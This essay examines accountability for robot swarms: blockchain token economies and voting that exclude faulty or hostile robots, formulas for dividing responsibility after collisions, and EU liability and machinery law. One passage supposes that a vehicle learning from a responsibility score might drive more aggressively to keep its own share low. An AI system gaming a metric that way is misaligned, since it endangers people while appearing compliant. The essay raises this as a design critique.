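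Three of the four risk tables list confusion about who owns or operates the swarm as a medium risk. The remedy is a clear marking or a QR code, usually on the robot itself. Such a label would help someone who trips over a courier robot. But on longer trips these robots would pass parcels to robots from other neighbourhoods, so if a parcel arrived damaged, the label would identify only the last carrier. The communities would also need a record of each handover.

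### Robots that stake tokens on their reports

A robot swarm can use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common, to keep a record that no single robot can alter. Each block in the ledger contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a change to an old block invalidates all the later ones. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, ran such a ledger on small wheeled robots. Byzantine robots are those that don't behave as intended, whether because of a fault or an attack.

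The robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. Each robot kept a copy of the ledger and exchanged updates with others within about 10 cm. A smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, combined their estimates.

A robot must stake 40 tokens to report an estimate. Once the contract has as many reports as there are robots, it rejects any that are too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest. Robots with accepted reports get their stakes back, plus an equal share of the stakes that the others lost. In the researchers' example, 16 robots stake 640 tokens and the contract rejects three reports. Those three robots lose a total of 120 tokens, and the other 13 each get back their 40 tokens plus about 9.2 more.

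Every robot also gets 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that it can start reporting. Blocks come at least 15 seconds apart, so ten hours contain at most 2,400 blocks and 12 free payments. If the contract rejected every report a robot made, that robot could therefore afford only six reports in that time, while an accurate robot could keep reporting.

### Results with 24 robots

In the main experiment, 24 real robots estimated how much of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25%, but up to nine of the robots (37.5%) were faulty and always reported 0%. The median error was 0.6 percentage points with no faulty robots and stayed below 2.2 points with nine. A plain average would have been off by about nine points. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots were faulty. The researchers ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. They also simulated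 swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, and the median error stayed below three points.

Published figures conflict on how far a report may differ from the swarm's estimate. The 2023 paper gives a limit of 20 percentage points. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) say the limit was 10. They include all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper.

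A limit of ten percentage points fits the results better than a limit of 20. If nine robots report 0% and the other 15 report exactly 25%, the first average is 15.6%. With a limit of 20 points, the contract would accept every false report. With a limit of ten, it would reject them and only just accept the honest reports, which are 9.4 points from the average. If ten robots were faulty, the honest reports would be 10.4 points away, and the contract would reject them too. In this idealised case, the method could therefore fail once about 40% of the robots are faulty.

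The ledger used modest computing and network resources. In a one-hour trial with eight real robots, it raised average processor use from about 5% to 31%. Memory use was about 25% without the ledger and reached 40% with it. After ten simulated hours with 120 robots, the ledger took up 73.6 megabytes. Each robot sent about two kilobytes a second on average, which the researchers put at less than 1% of its wireless capacity. The delay is a more serious restriction, because a robot about to hit somebody can't wait 15 seconds for the next block. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving such urgent decisions to the individual robot.

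The token system can also be unfair. In one simulation, two honest robots earned substantially fewer tokens than the others because they based their first estimates on only a few readings, and those estimates were inaccurate. This hardly matters in a laboratory, but it would matter if the robots had different owners and tokens determined which robots got paid work.

### Letting robots vote one another out

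The 2023 method assumes a fixed membership. Zakir and colleagues wanted robots to be able to join and leave, as they might if several companies used the same area. Open membership makes it easier to bring in hostile robots. Those robots can also read the contract's public limit and keep their false reports just inside it.

The 2026 system therefore lets the robots vote. Each robot privately lists its suspects, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a minimum number of valid estimates. The researchers tried minimums of one and ten, and ten worked better.

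In the hardest simulation, two hostile robots joined for every robot that the swarm removed. With a minimum of ten, hostile robots peaked at as much as 80% of the swarm and fell below a third by the end. The peak was as high as 100% with a minimum of one. But the researchers admitted no new hostile robots in the last 15 minutes, so the simulation doesn't establish that the swarm could withstand a continuous attack. They also ran each of the four settings once with real robots, starting with a swarm of eight, and the numbers fell in a broadly similar way.

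The swarm removed some honest robots by mistake. Its members treated nearly identical estimates from three or more robots as possible collusion between hostile robots, but honest robots also send similar estimates as they converge on the right answer.

Keeping the reasons for a vote private makes the system harder to cheat, but also harder to hold to account. The ledger shows which robots voted for a removal, but not why. If competitors owned the voting robots, a company couldn't tell whether its robot was removed because it was faulty or because the competitors didn't want it there. In an appeal, the other owners would have to disclose how their robots choose suspects, which would also give that information to any hostile owner.

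Zakir and colleagues suggest that people should set the rules, such as the share of votes needed and the conditions for an emergency pause, while robots make routine decisions within them. A required delay before a new rule took effect would give a supervisor time to reject it. This division is sensible, but the experiments didn't test it, because the designers had fixed all the rules beforehand.

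### Detecting the odd one out

The ledger systems judge a robot by its reports. In Raveendra and colleagues' system, SyncSBC, each robot instead uses a neural network to work out from its own distance readings whether the whole group is clustering, circling or spreading out. The robots then exchange their conclusions with neighbours and agree on one at nearly the same time, so that they can switch to a new behaviour together.

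The classifier was right more than 95% of the time on simulated test data. The training and test data came from the same recordings of eight simulated robots, so this figure is probably somewhat optimistic for a swarm in a new environment. The average delay between the first and last robot adopting the common conclusion was less than one second in simulation, compared with more than ten for methods that only seek agreement. With eight real robots, it was less than three seconds, compared with more than 15. These delays do not measure how long the swarm takes to detect a fault.

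The researchers demonstrated fault detection in two scenarios. In one, they halted a robot while the others spread out. In the other, they gave two robots different control rules from the rest. In both cases, the estimated likelihood of a fault rose for the affected robots. The paper gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to fault detection.

SyncSBC treats a robot as abnormal when it keeps reaching a different conclusion from the others. If 16 robots blocked a corridor by driving in a ring, the system could correctly classify this as circling and find nothing wrong. But it might flag a robot that left the ring to let a bed through. Each robot also assesses itself, which works for a broken motor but not for a hostile robot that hides the result.

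### Tolerating faults and answering for them

Fault tolerance means that a system keeps working when some of its parts fail. It doesn't make anyone accountable for the failure, and it can discourage investigation, since an owner whose swarm still works well with nine faulty robots has little reason to find out what is wrong with them.

Strobel and colleagues list several reasons why a robot might always report 0% white tiles. Its wheels may be spinning on a black tile, its sensor may have a loose screw, its software may have crashed, or an attacker may control it. The ledger entry is the same in each case, but the first person to question might be a mechanic, a programmer or whoever was in charge of security, depending on the cause.

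A ledger is most useful as evidence when the robots belong to several owners who don't trust one another. Each robot signs its messages, so its owner can't plausibly deny that it sent them. Every robot holds a copy of the record, so investigators need to recover only one, even if the rest are lost. In the imagined hospital, a shared record like this would be much better than the four separate logs with different clocks. Zakir and colleagues add that a ledger could record who proposed a rule and who voted for it, which would help an auditor judge whether the rule was legitimate.

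Suppose 24 floating sensors monitor a lake, and three of them, near a factory outflow, detect heavy pollution. A contract like the one from 2023 might reject their reports as outliers, take their tokens and record the water as clean. The swarm would have treated its most important measurements as faults. But the three reports would remain in the ledger, so the lake's managers couldn't later claim that no sensor had detected pollution.

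This record is mostly about the robots, so it wouldn't explain why somebody chose an averaging rule for a task that depends on finding local pollution, or whose job it was to check rejected reports. A signature proves that a sensor sent a reading but doesn't prove that the reading was true. Investigators would also need a register that links each robot to its owner and names the people who approved the rules. If one of the sensors injured a swimmer, the ledger might contain only its pollution reports, without the motor commands and human interventions that Winfield and colleagues would record.

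Strobel and colleagues warn that the ledger's contents are no longer trustworthy if an attacker controls more than half the robots. A company that owns the whole swarm already controls all of them, so the ledger protects the company against a few hacked robots but doesn't protect the public against the company. In that case, regularly sending a regulator a copy of an ordinary log might be a better safeguard and cost less. Zakir and colleagues also describe keeping the ledger on a public blockchain outside the swarm, which would remove it from the owner's control but requires robots that can connect to an outside network.

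## Calculating each robot's share of responsibility for a failure

A swarm's ledger can show that several robots made mistakes before an accident, but not how much each mistake contributed to it. Some computer scientists try to calculate these contributions. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an automatic procedure for dividing responsibility among machines that have broken a safety rule together. They hope to reduce the large amount of human labour that investigators now need for this. The procedure gives each machine a number between 0 and 1, but people can easily read more into that number than the calculation supports.

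### Three robots that all make a mistake

Suppose robot A drives into a hospital corridor without permission. Robots B and C should have left by then, but both are still there, side by side, and A runs into them. If just one had stayed, A would still have hit it. The collision therefore required A's error and an error by at least one of B and C.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a joint result among the participants according to their average contribution. The calculation here treats the robots' errors as happening one after another, in every possible order. Each robot's share is the fraction of those orders in which its error triggers the collision.

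| Order of errors | Error that completes the collision |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the collision in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C each complete it in one, so each has a share of 1/6.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead count the fewest other things that would have had to change for a given error to decide the outcome. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Without A's error there would have been no collision, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. Removing B's error alone would not have prevented a collision, because A would still have hit C. B's error becomes decisive only if C has left, which is one change, so B's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C's degree is also 1/2.

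These degrees add up to 2, while the Shapley shares add up to 1 because they are averages over the orders in the table, each of which assigns the whole collision to one robot. Chockler and Halpern assess each robot separately instead of dividing up the collision, so their degrees don't have to add up to 1. In their example, a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five of the voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6, and the eleven degrees add up to almost 2.

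An insurer who has to split one bill needs shares that add up to one. An engineer deciding what to fix may learn more from Chockler and Halpern's measure, since A's degree of 1 means that correcting A alone would have prevented the collision. Their measure also seems closer to how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which the measure predicted participants' judgments about members of a group better than two simpler models did.

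### Replaying the accident with safer choices

Niu and colleagues use the Shapley value. Their procedure needs a model of where the machines can be, what they can do and how likely each action is to succeed. It also needs a definition of an unsafe state, such as two vehicles in the same place, and a record of what the machines did up to the accident. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a recorded moment and a group of machines, and put every machine where it really was at that moment.
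2. Let the machines in the group take the safest actions available, while the others repeat what they really did.
3. From the next moment on, let all the machines act as safely as possible, and calculate the chance that an accident still happens.
4. Repeat this for every moment and every possible group, and add up each group's results over all the moments.
5. Work out how much the total falls when a particular machine joins a group, averaged over all orders of joining. Divide this by the sum for all the machines, so that the shares add up to one.

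This calculation starts from the accident and corrects the machines one by one, whereas the one in the table above starts with no errors and adds them. In the corridor example, both give shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Because the third step assumes that everyone acts perfectly from the next moment on, an error adds nothing to a robot's share if somebody could still have corrected it. In a model where every action succeeds, only the last moment at which the machines could have avoided the accident affects the shares. A car that drifts into the wrong lane gets no share for drifting if it still had time to steer back, although an investigator would want to know why it drifted.

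### Three simulated crashes

Niu and colleagues tried the procedure on three crash scenarios from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which they recreated in a driving simulator.

| Crash | Shares | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a pedestrian who is standing still | 1 for the car that hits the pedestrian, 0 for the other | 3.0 seconds |
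| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, while an SUV drives in the motorcycle's lane | 0.5 each for the car and the motorcycle, 0 for the SUV | 88.5 seconds |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.6 seconds |

The results are plausible, but most people could have guessed two of them because the scenarios were so simple. Each road had 8 to 12 cells, each about as long as a vehicle and as wide as a lane. A vehicle could move forward, move diagonally or stop, and its actions always succeeded. This model leaves out speed and braking distance, which are usually very important to investigators of real crashes.

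In the second crash, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the collision by stopping, but the procedure would still have given each a share of 0.5 if both had needed to stop. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes these cases, giving each vehicle a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second. This matters for planning repairs because fixing one vehicle is enough in the first case, while both need fixing in the second.

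### Which behaviour counts as correct

The procedure compares what a vehicle did with the safest thing it could have done, regardless of the traffic rules. A court would probably hold the driver making the U-turn more responsible than the motorcyclist, since turning traffic normally has to give way. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and convention. They would also have to extend it to handle pile-ups.

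*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) adds these duties. Its software first calculates a degree of responsibility based on Chockler and Halpern's, then checks whether each participant had a duty and broke it. A robot can therefore be a cause of an accident without being at fault if it followed its rules, or be at fault for breaking a rule even when that made no difference to the outcome. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was at fault changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the standard has a large influence on the result.

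Experts may not agree on one standard. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations, because people have different expectations of the right strategy. It proposes listing these explanations, with reasons for each, instead of naming a single decisive step. Such a list would be less convenient for an insurer but would describe cases like the U-turn more accurately.

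### What the model lets a machine do

In the third crash, the truck's share is 0 because the researchers assumed it could only keep driving. If they had assumed it could brake in time, the truck and the SUV would each have had a share of 0.5. The assumption may well be fair for a heavy truck on a highway, but the result depends on that prior judgment.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, examine differences in ability more closely. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. One car stopping would have been enough, so even with both braking, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable 88%:

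First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first bracket in each line is how much the car's failure to brake raises the risk if the other car brakes, and the second is the increase if the other car doesn't. Niu and colleagues' last step would rescale these numbers to about 0.73 and 0.27, which hides that part of the risk was unavoidable.

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. This makes sense for two drivers who both chose not to brake, but it would be a bad rule for manufacturers. If the first car's brakes had been as poor as the second's, its share would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.32. A fair system would need a separate duty to fit good brakes, so that a company couldn't reduce its responsibility by making a worse car.

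The modeller also has to decide which events to include. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that contains only the two throws, both are causes. If the model also includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

### What the record leaves out

Suppose two controllers send a robot arm the same dangerous command, and the arm locks before it can carry out the second one. A log of messages would look the same as if both commands had taken effect. Du and Chen tested pairs of incidents like this and found that only a method that checks the physical effect of each command can distinguish the two incidents in a pair.

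Du and Chen's software has each participant sign its messages, name the earlier messages it is acting on and state the effect it intends. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the calculation blamed an innocent participant in all 450 tests. With signatures, the forgeries failed verification and didn't affect the result. But signatures can't reveal influence that is never recorded. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, the calculation missed 15.7% of the responsibility.

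A complete log isn't enough to assign responsibility either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of failures in 127 systems of software agents, in which the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that a method using Shapley values identified the step in up to 36.2% of cases, so it would still miss the step most of the time. These agents exchange text, so the figures are only a rough guide to robots.

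Du and Chen report that their software had a lower error than the Shapley value (0.159 against 0.223) in a test with software agents that solve maths problems. However, the test's correct answers follow the same combination of Chockler and Halpern's measure and duties that the software calculates, so the test favours the software. With the smallest language model, the Shapley value still did better. More convincingly, the software blamed nobody in 300 simulated accidents without a culprit. Language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Du and Chen have not yet tested the software on physical robots.

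### Computing time

Each additional robot doubles the number of groups to consider. The number of possible situations grows faster, because the model has to cover every combination of positions and actions. The pedestrian crash has up to 12² × 4² = 2,304 combinations for two cars, and the U-turn has up to 8³ × 4³ = 32,768 for three vehicles. Ten robots on the pedestrian crash's 12 cells would have up to about 65 quadrillion combinations.

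Niu and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The first divides responsibility only among robots that could each have noticeably reduced the danger by acting differently on their own. This is much faster but can change the result. If the corridor case is treated as a single decision, neither B nor C could have prevented the collision alone, so the shortcut would exclude both and raise A's share from 2/3 to 1. If A had been unable to stop, the shortcut would assign no responsibility to any robot, even though B and C could have prevented the collision by both leaving.

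The second shortcut leaves out faraway machines, on the assumption that their influence fades with distance. This is reasonable on a road, and the researchers prove a limit on the error it causes. It would be riskier in a hospital where robots share a coordination layer, because a false report from a storeroom can stop a cleaning robot on another floor.

Du and Chen's software has a similar limit. It can handle about eight possible causes in one second, and the time doubles with each additional cause. At that rate, 20 causes would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. Such delays may be acceptable after a serious accident, when an investigation takes months anyway, but not when deciding what a fleet should do next.

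### Penalties among simulated agents

A different approach is to correct machines while they are running. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, AIES 2025) proposes software that logs what agents do, looks for harmful patterns and intervenes, for example by reducing an agent's reward. In the paper's simulation, agents share a limited resource and are penalized for hoarding it. Alqithami varied the number of agents, the size of the penalty, how much the agents could observe and whether the system redistributed part of the resource.

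According to the abstract, the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations, with up to 100 agents. But the methods and the table of results cover only 10 or 50 agents, and the results are mixed. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.2 increased inequality in six of the eight comparisons and lowered the average reward in four. In the runs with 50 agents, the higher penalty and better observation, the average reward was about 240 with redistribution and 4 without it. The table has no runs without the accountability software, so it can't show how much the software helped.

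Alqithami mentions a measure of each agent's contribution to a bad outcome, but gives no formula or results for it. His agents are also very unlike physical robots, because they only request amounts from a shared pool and can't block a door or run into anyone. Penalties change their behavior because they learn from rewards. A penalty wouldn't change the behavior of a delivery robot with a fixed program, so the robot's owner would have to change the program instead.

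### Machines that consider their own responsibility

In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) want machines to calculate their own share of responsibility before they act. A vehicle would consider both how soon it would arrive and how much responsibility it might bear for an accident. The researchers expect this to make machines more cautious.

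They also want tools for courts and investigators. Without these, they argue, society would automate transport and manufacturing but need far more people to judge every failure. Formal methods could also identify the minimum that machines have to record. In one of their examples, an enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and a second enemy then pours it away, so the traveller dies of thirst. He would still have died if only one enemy had acted, so neither is responsible under a simple test of what made the difference. The Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's measure can both give each enemy 1/2, at least in a model that leaves out how he died.

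The case for better tools is stronger than the case for building the calculation into the machine, because a machine designed to keep its own share of responsibility low may not make anyone safer. Under Niu and colleagues' measure, a car that speeds up until it can no longer stop bears no responsibility if the other car could still have braked afterwards. A vehicle that learned from this score might drive more aggressively. Designers would have to penalise the danger itself as well as the vehicle's share of responsibility.

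A robot's share of responsibility is different from a person's blame. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately leave out intentions, which matter for moral judgments. Yazdanpanah and colleagues likewise say they don't want to treat a machine as liable. They think a judge would also have to consider the manufacturers, the designers of the decision software and those in charge of the infrastructure.

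### From the robot to a company

None of these numbers identifies who has to explain the collision in the corridor. Robot A's share is 2/3 in all the following cases.

| Why A entered the corridor | Who should probably explain it |
|---|---|
| Every robot of this model misreads the signal to wait | The maker |
| The traffic map has no waiting point at the entrance | The integrator |
| Staff switched off the permission check to save time | The operator |

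Reid and colleagues distinguish between finding the agent that caused an outcome and finding who authorised its action. Niu and colleagues' procedure addresses only the first question. Adding up the shares of each company's robots doesn't answer the second, because the result depends on whom the calculation treats as one participant. Suppose one company owns both B and C. Its robots' shares add up to 1/3, but if the calculation treats the company as a single participant that either clears the corridor or doesn't, the company and A's owner get 1/2 each. If one company owns A and B instead, its robots' shares add up to 5/6, but treating it as a single participant gives it the whole share and C's owner nothing. Companies would therefore have good reason to dispute which method to use.

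Responsibility is even harder to assign for the deadlock in the imagined hospital. The calculation would probably assign all of it to the carrier, because the carrier could have ended the deadlock by backing up, while the door robot had no safe way to open the door. Yet the carrier's program was sensible, and the real fault was a missing rule. Reid and colleagues describe harms that arise from many individually reasonable actions and that an investigator can attribute only to the agents as a set. Attributing the deadlock to the robots as a set would still leave out whoever should have written the rule.

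An investigator could include people and companies in the model alongside the robots. Du and Chen's software allows this, and it can also treat a failure to act as a cause. In 74 simulated incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt. The software attributed all of them to the missing order rather than to the robot, which had followed its instructions. It could do this only because the researchers had specified beforehand who was responsible for giving the order. In the hospital, it could find the integrator at fault for the missing waiting point only if the companies had already agreed that the integrator should add one.

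## Who pays for harm under European law

Someone hurt when two robots collide needs a company that is legally required to pay, however a calculation divides responsibility between the robots. In the European Union, two laws largely determine which company that is. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers compensation for harm from defective products. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements that machines must meet before anyone sells or uses them. Together, these laws protect an injured person fairly well if one company supplied the robots as a system, but much less well if the robots met by chance.

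### When the two laws start

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Each member state must write it into national law by that date, and many will probably be late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 states as having started and 13 as having made no significant progress. It did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). The Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft by early December (Matheson, *The New EU Product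 Liability Directive*, 2026).

These delays matter because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. In a country that is late, she would have to use the old national rules and perhaps sue the state for the delay.

The Machinery Regulation needs no national legislation. It applies throughout the EU from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

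Older products stay under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which also doesn't require proof of fault but lacks the new rules on evidence. If a robot sold in 2025 collides with one sold in 2027, a court may have to apply both regimes to one accident. A substantial modification or update can bring an old robot under the new regime, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a Jones Day commentary on Mondaq.

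### A collision in a German hospital

Suppose a German hospital buys a linen robot and a medicine robot from different makers in spring 2027. A third company's fleet software directs both, and an integrator connects everything to the building's lifts and doors. One afternoon the software sends both robots into the same junction. Both brake, but the heavily loaded linen robot slides into the medicine robot, which tips over and breaks a visitor's hip. Her treatment, lost wages and broken phone come to €60,000.

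She can consider suing four companies.

| Company | Why it might be liable | What it would probably reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the linen robot | It made a product that may be defective (Article 8) | The brakes worked, but the software gave a bad order |
| Maker of the medicine robot | The same | The robot was stable until another one hit it |
| Fleet software company | Software counts as a product (Article 4) | The robots reported the wrong positions or braking distances |
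| Integrator | It supplied the combined system as a product, or substantially modified a robot (Article 8) | It provided a service, which the Directive generally doesn't cover |

If a robot's maker is based outside the EU, she can claim compensation from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. The hospital is not in the table because it only used the robots. It might still owe her compensation under ordinary negligence law, for example if staff had ignored earlier near misses. If the hospital had built the system for its own use, it could count as a manufacturer.

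Software is a product however the company supplies it, including as a cloud service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). This matters for fleets because their software often runs on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable. For example, if the hospital used Open-RMF with its default judge, the integrator might be liable for harm caused by a rule that volunteers wrote.

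The fleet software can also be a component of each robot, because the Directive's definition includes digital services connected to a product. A robot's maker is then liable if the software makes its robot defective, provided the maker agreed to the connection. According to the Directive's recitals, making a connection technically possible doesn't count as agreement, so supporting VDA 5050 wouldn't by itself make a maker liable for every controller a hospital might connect. A maker that approves a particular controller takes on more liability, which could discourage makers from testing and approving combinations, even though hospitals need them to.

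### What the visitor has to prove

Under Article 10, the visitor has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem* lists the same factor in the German draft. This factor weakens the medicine robot maker's defence. A company that sells robots to hospitals with mixed fleets can foresee a bump at walking pace, so its robot may well be defective if such a bump topples it. Fleet software that assumes every robot can stop within a metre is arguably defective if loaded linen robots need two metres.

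The companies hold most of the evidence. If the visitor presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A&O Shearman notes that this includes documents the defendant must first compile from existing information. A German court could therefore order the software company to put its commands and both robots' position reports on one timeline, but only if those records exist.

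Article 10 also contains several presumptions, which a company can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

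The last presumption may help less with several robots than with one, because the visitor has to apply it to each product separately. Suppose an expert concludes that a single defect caused the accident, with a 45% probability that it was in the software, 35% in the linen robot's brakes and 20% in the medicine robot's stability. One of the products was certainly defective, but none was more likely than not to be the cause. The Directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so courts in different countries could decide this case differently. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", but this only makes it easier to show difficulty, not to show that a particular product was the likely cause.

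The visitor could largely avoid the problem by claiming against the integrator for the system as a whole, since the system was unsafe whichever part failed. But the visitor would first have to show that the parts formed a system and that the integrator made it.

### When linked robots become one machine

Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation treats several machines as one if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" for the same end. Whoever makes such an assembly is its manufacturer if they market it under their own name or put it into service for their own use. The manufacturer has to assess the whole assembly's safety and keep technical documentation for at least ten years. By drawing up the EU declaration of conformity, it takes responsibility for meeting the Regulation's requirements.

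A production line in which one robot arm passes parts to the next clearly qualifies. The hospital's robots are a harder case. The European Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive, which had a very similar definition, lists three criteria: a common function, a common control system, and machines that affect one another so much that they need a joint risk assessment. It excludes connected machines that work independently. The hospital's robots share a control system, and the collision is good evidence that they affect each other. But the integrator could argue that carrying linen and carrying medicine are separate functions. That argument would be weaker if one robot had to open a door for the other.

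If the robots do form an assembly, the integrator is most likely its manufacturer, and Annex III of the Regulation gives it duties that no robot's maker could fulfil alone. A stop control, including an emergency stop, must also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. An emergency button on the medicine robot might therefore have to stop the linen robot too. A lost network connection must not create a hazard. If the integrator neglected one of these requirements and the visitor was hurt as a result, the court would presume under the Directive that the system was defective, which would make her claim easier to prove.

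The two laws define "manufacturer" separately, so the integrator could be one under the Regulation and still deny being one under the Directive. It would probably have trouble persuading a judge, after someone was hurt, that the installation was only a service, because it had already signed a declaration treating the installation as a machine.

Responsibility can also pass to whoever changes the system later. Under Article 18, a company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machines affected. A change meets this definition only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A new right-of-way rule that sends more robots through a busy junction could make a collision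 more likely without meeting the definition.

### Supervisors and safety records

The old Machinery Directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements, according to a background document published by the Austrian Parliament. The new Regulation instead provides for a supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, a change also described by the agricultural machinery association CEMA. The Regulation excludes road vehicles and aircraft, so it doesn't apply to robotaxis or delivery drones.

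Where a robot needs this supervisory function, Annex III requires the function to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation and surroundings and to warn her of danger. She must be able to stop or start the robot remotely, or move it to a safe position. The robot may not operate unless the function is active. The OFFSET system would have struggled to meet this standard at Fort Campbell, where its display sometimes ran half a minute late. But Annex III describes the supervision of one machine and doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise.

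The Regulation requires several kinds of records.

| Record | Which machines | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All machinery | 10 years after the manufacturer places it on the market |
| Log of interventions and new versions of the safety software | Machines with such software | 5 years after each upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions | Autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve through learning | 1 year after collection |

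Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software, including authorised ones, as Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* notes.

The record of decisions would be the most useful to the visitor, but she may not get it. The Directive gives her three years to sue, but a robot's maker may delete that record after one year. If both robots run fixed programs, no such record is required. Under the Regulation, the last two records in the table are meant for authorities that check whether a machine complies, so a company might dispute whether a court can order it to disclose them to her. The rules also don't require different makers' robots to use the same clock. The hospital could demand common timestamps and three years of storage in its contracts.

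### Collecting from one company

If the court holds the software company, the integrator and the medicine robot's maker liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the visitor can demand the full €60,000 from any one of them. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others under Article 14 and national law. Calculated shares of responsibility could be useful at this stage, because the companies have to divide the cost and the visitor no longer has to wait for the result. Article 15 prevents the companies from using a contract to escape their liability to her.

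The rule matters most if one of the companies can't pay. If their shares of the liability are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the software company is bankrupt, German law divides its share between the other two in proportion to their own.

| | Share | Final payment if each owes only its share | Final payment under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 50% | €0 | €0 |
| Integrator | 30% | €18,000 | €36,000 |
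| Maker of the medicine robot | 20% | €12,000 | €24,000 |
| Visitor receives | | €30,000 | €60,000 |

The medicine robot's maker ends up paying twice its share, although it may not have chosen the software company. That is hard on a small manufacturer, but unlike the visitor, it can insure itself or refuse to work with an uninsured partner. The law also protects small software companies. One that supplies a component to a larger manufacturer can agree with it in advance that the manufacturer won't claim the money back.

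Florida, by contrast, generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33% at fault for a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was therefore about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

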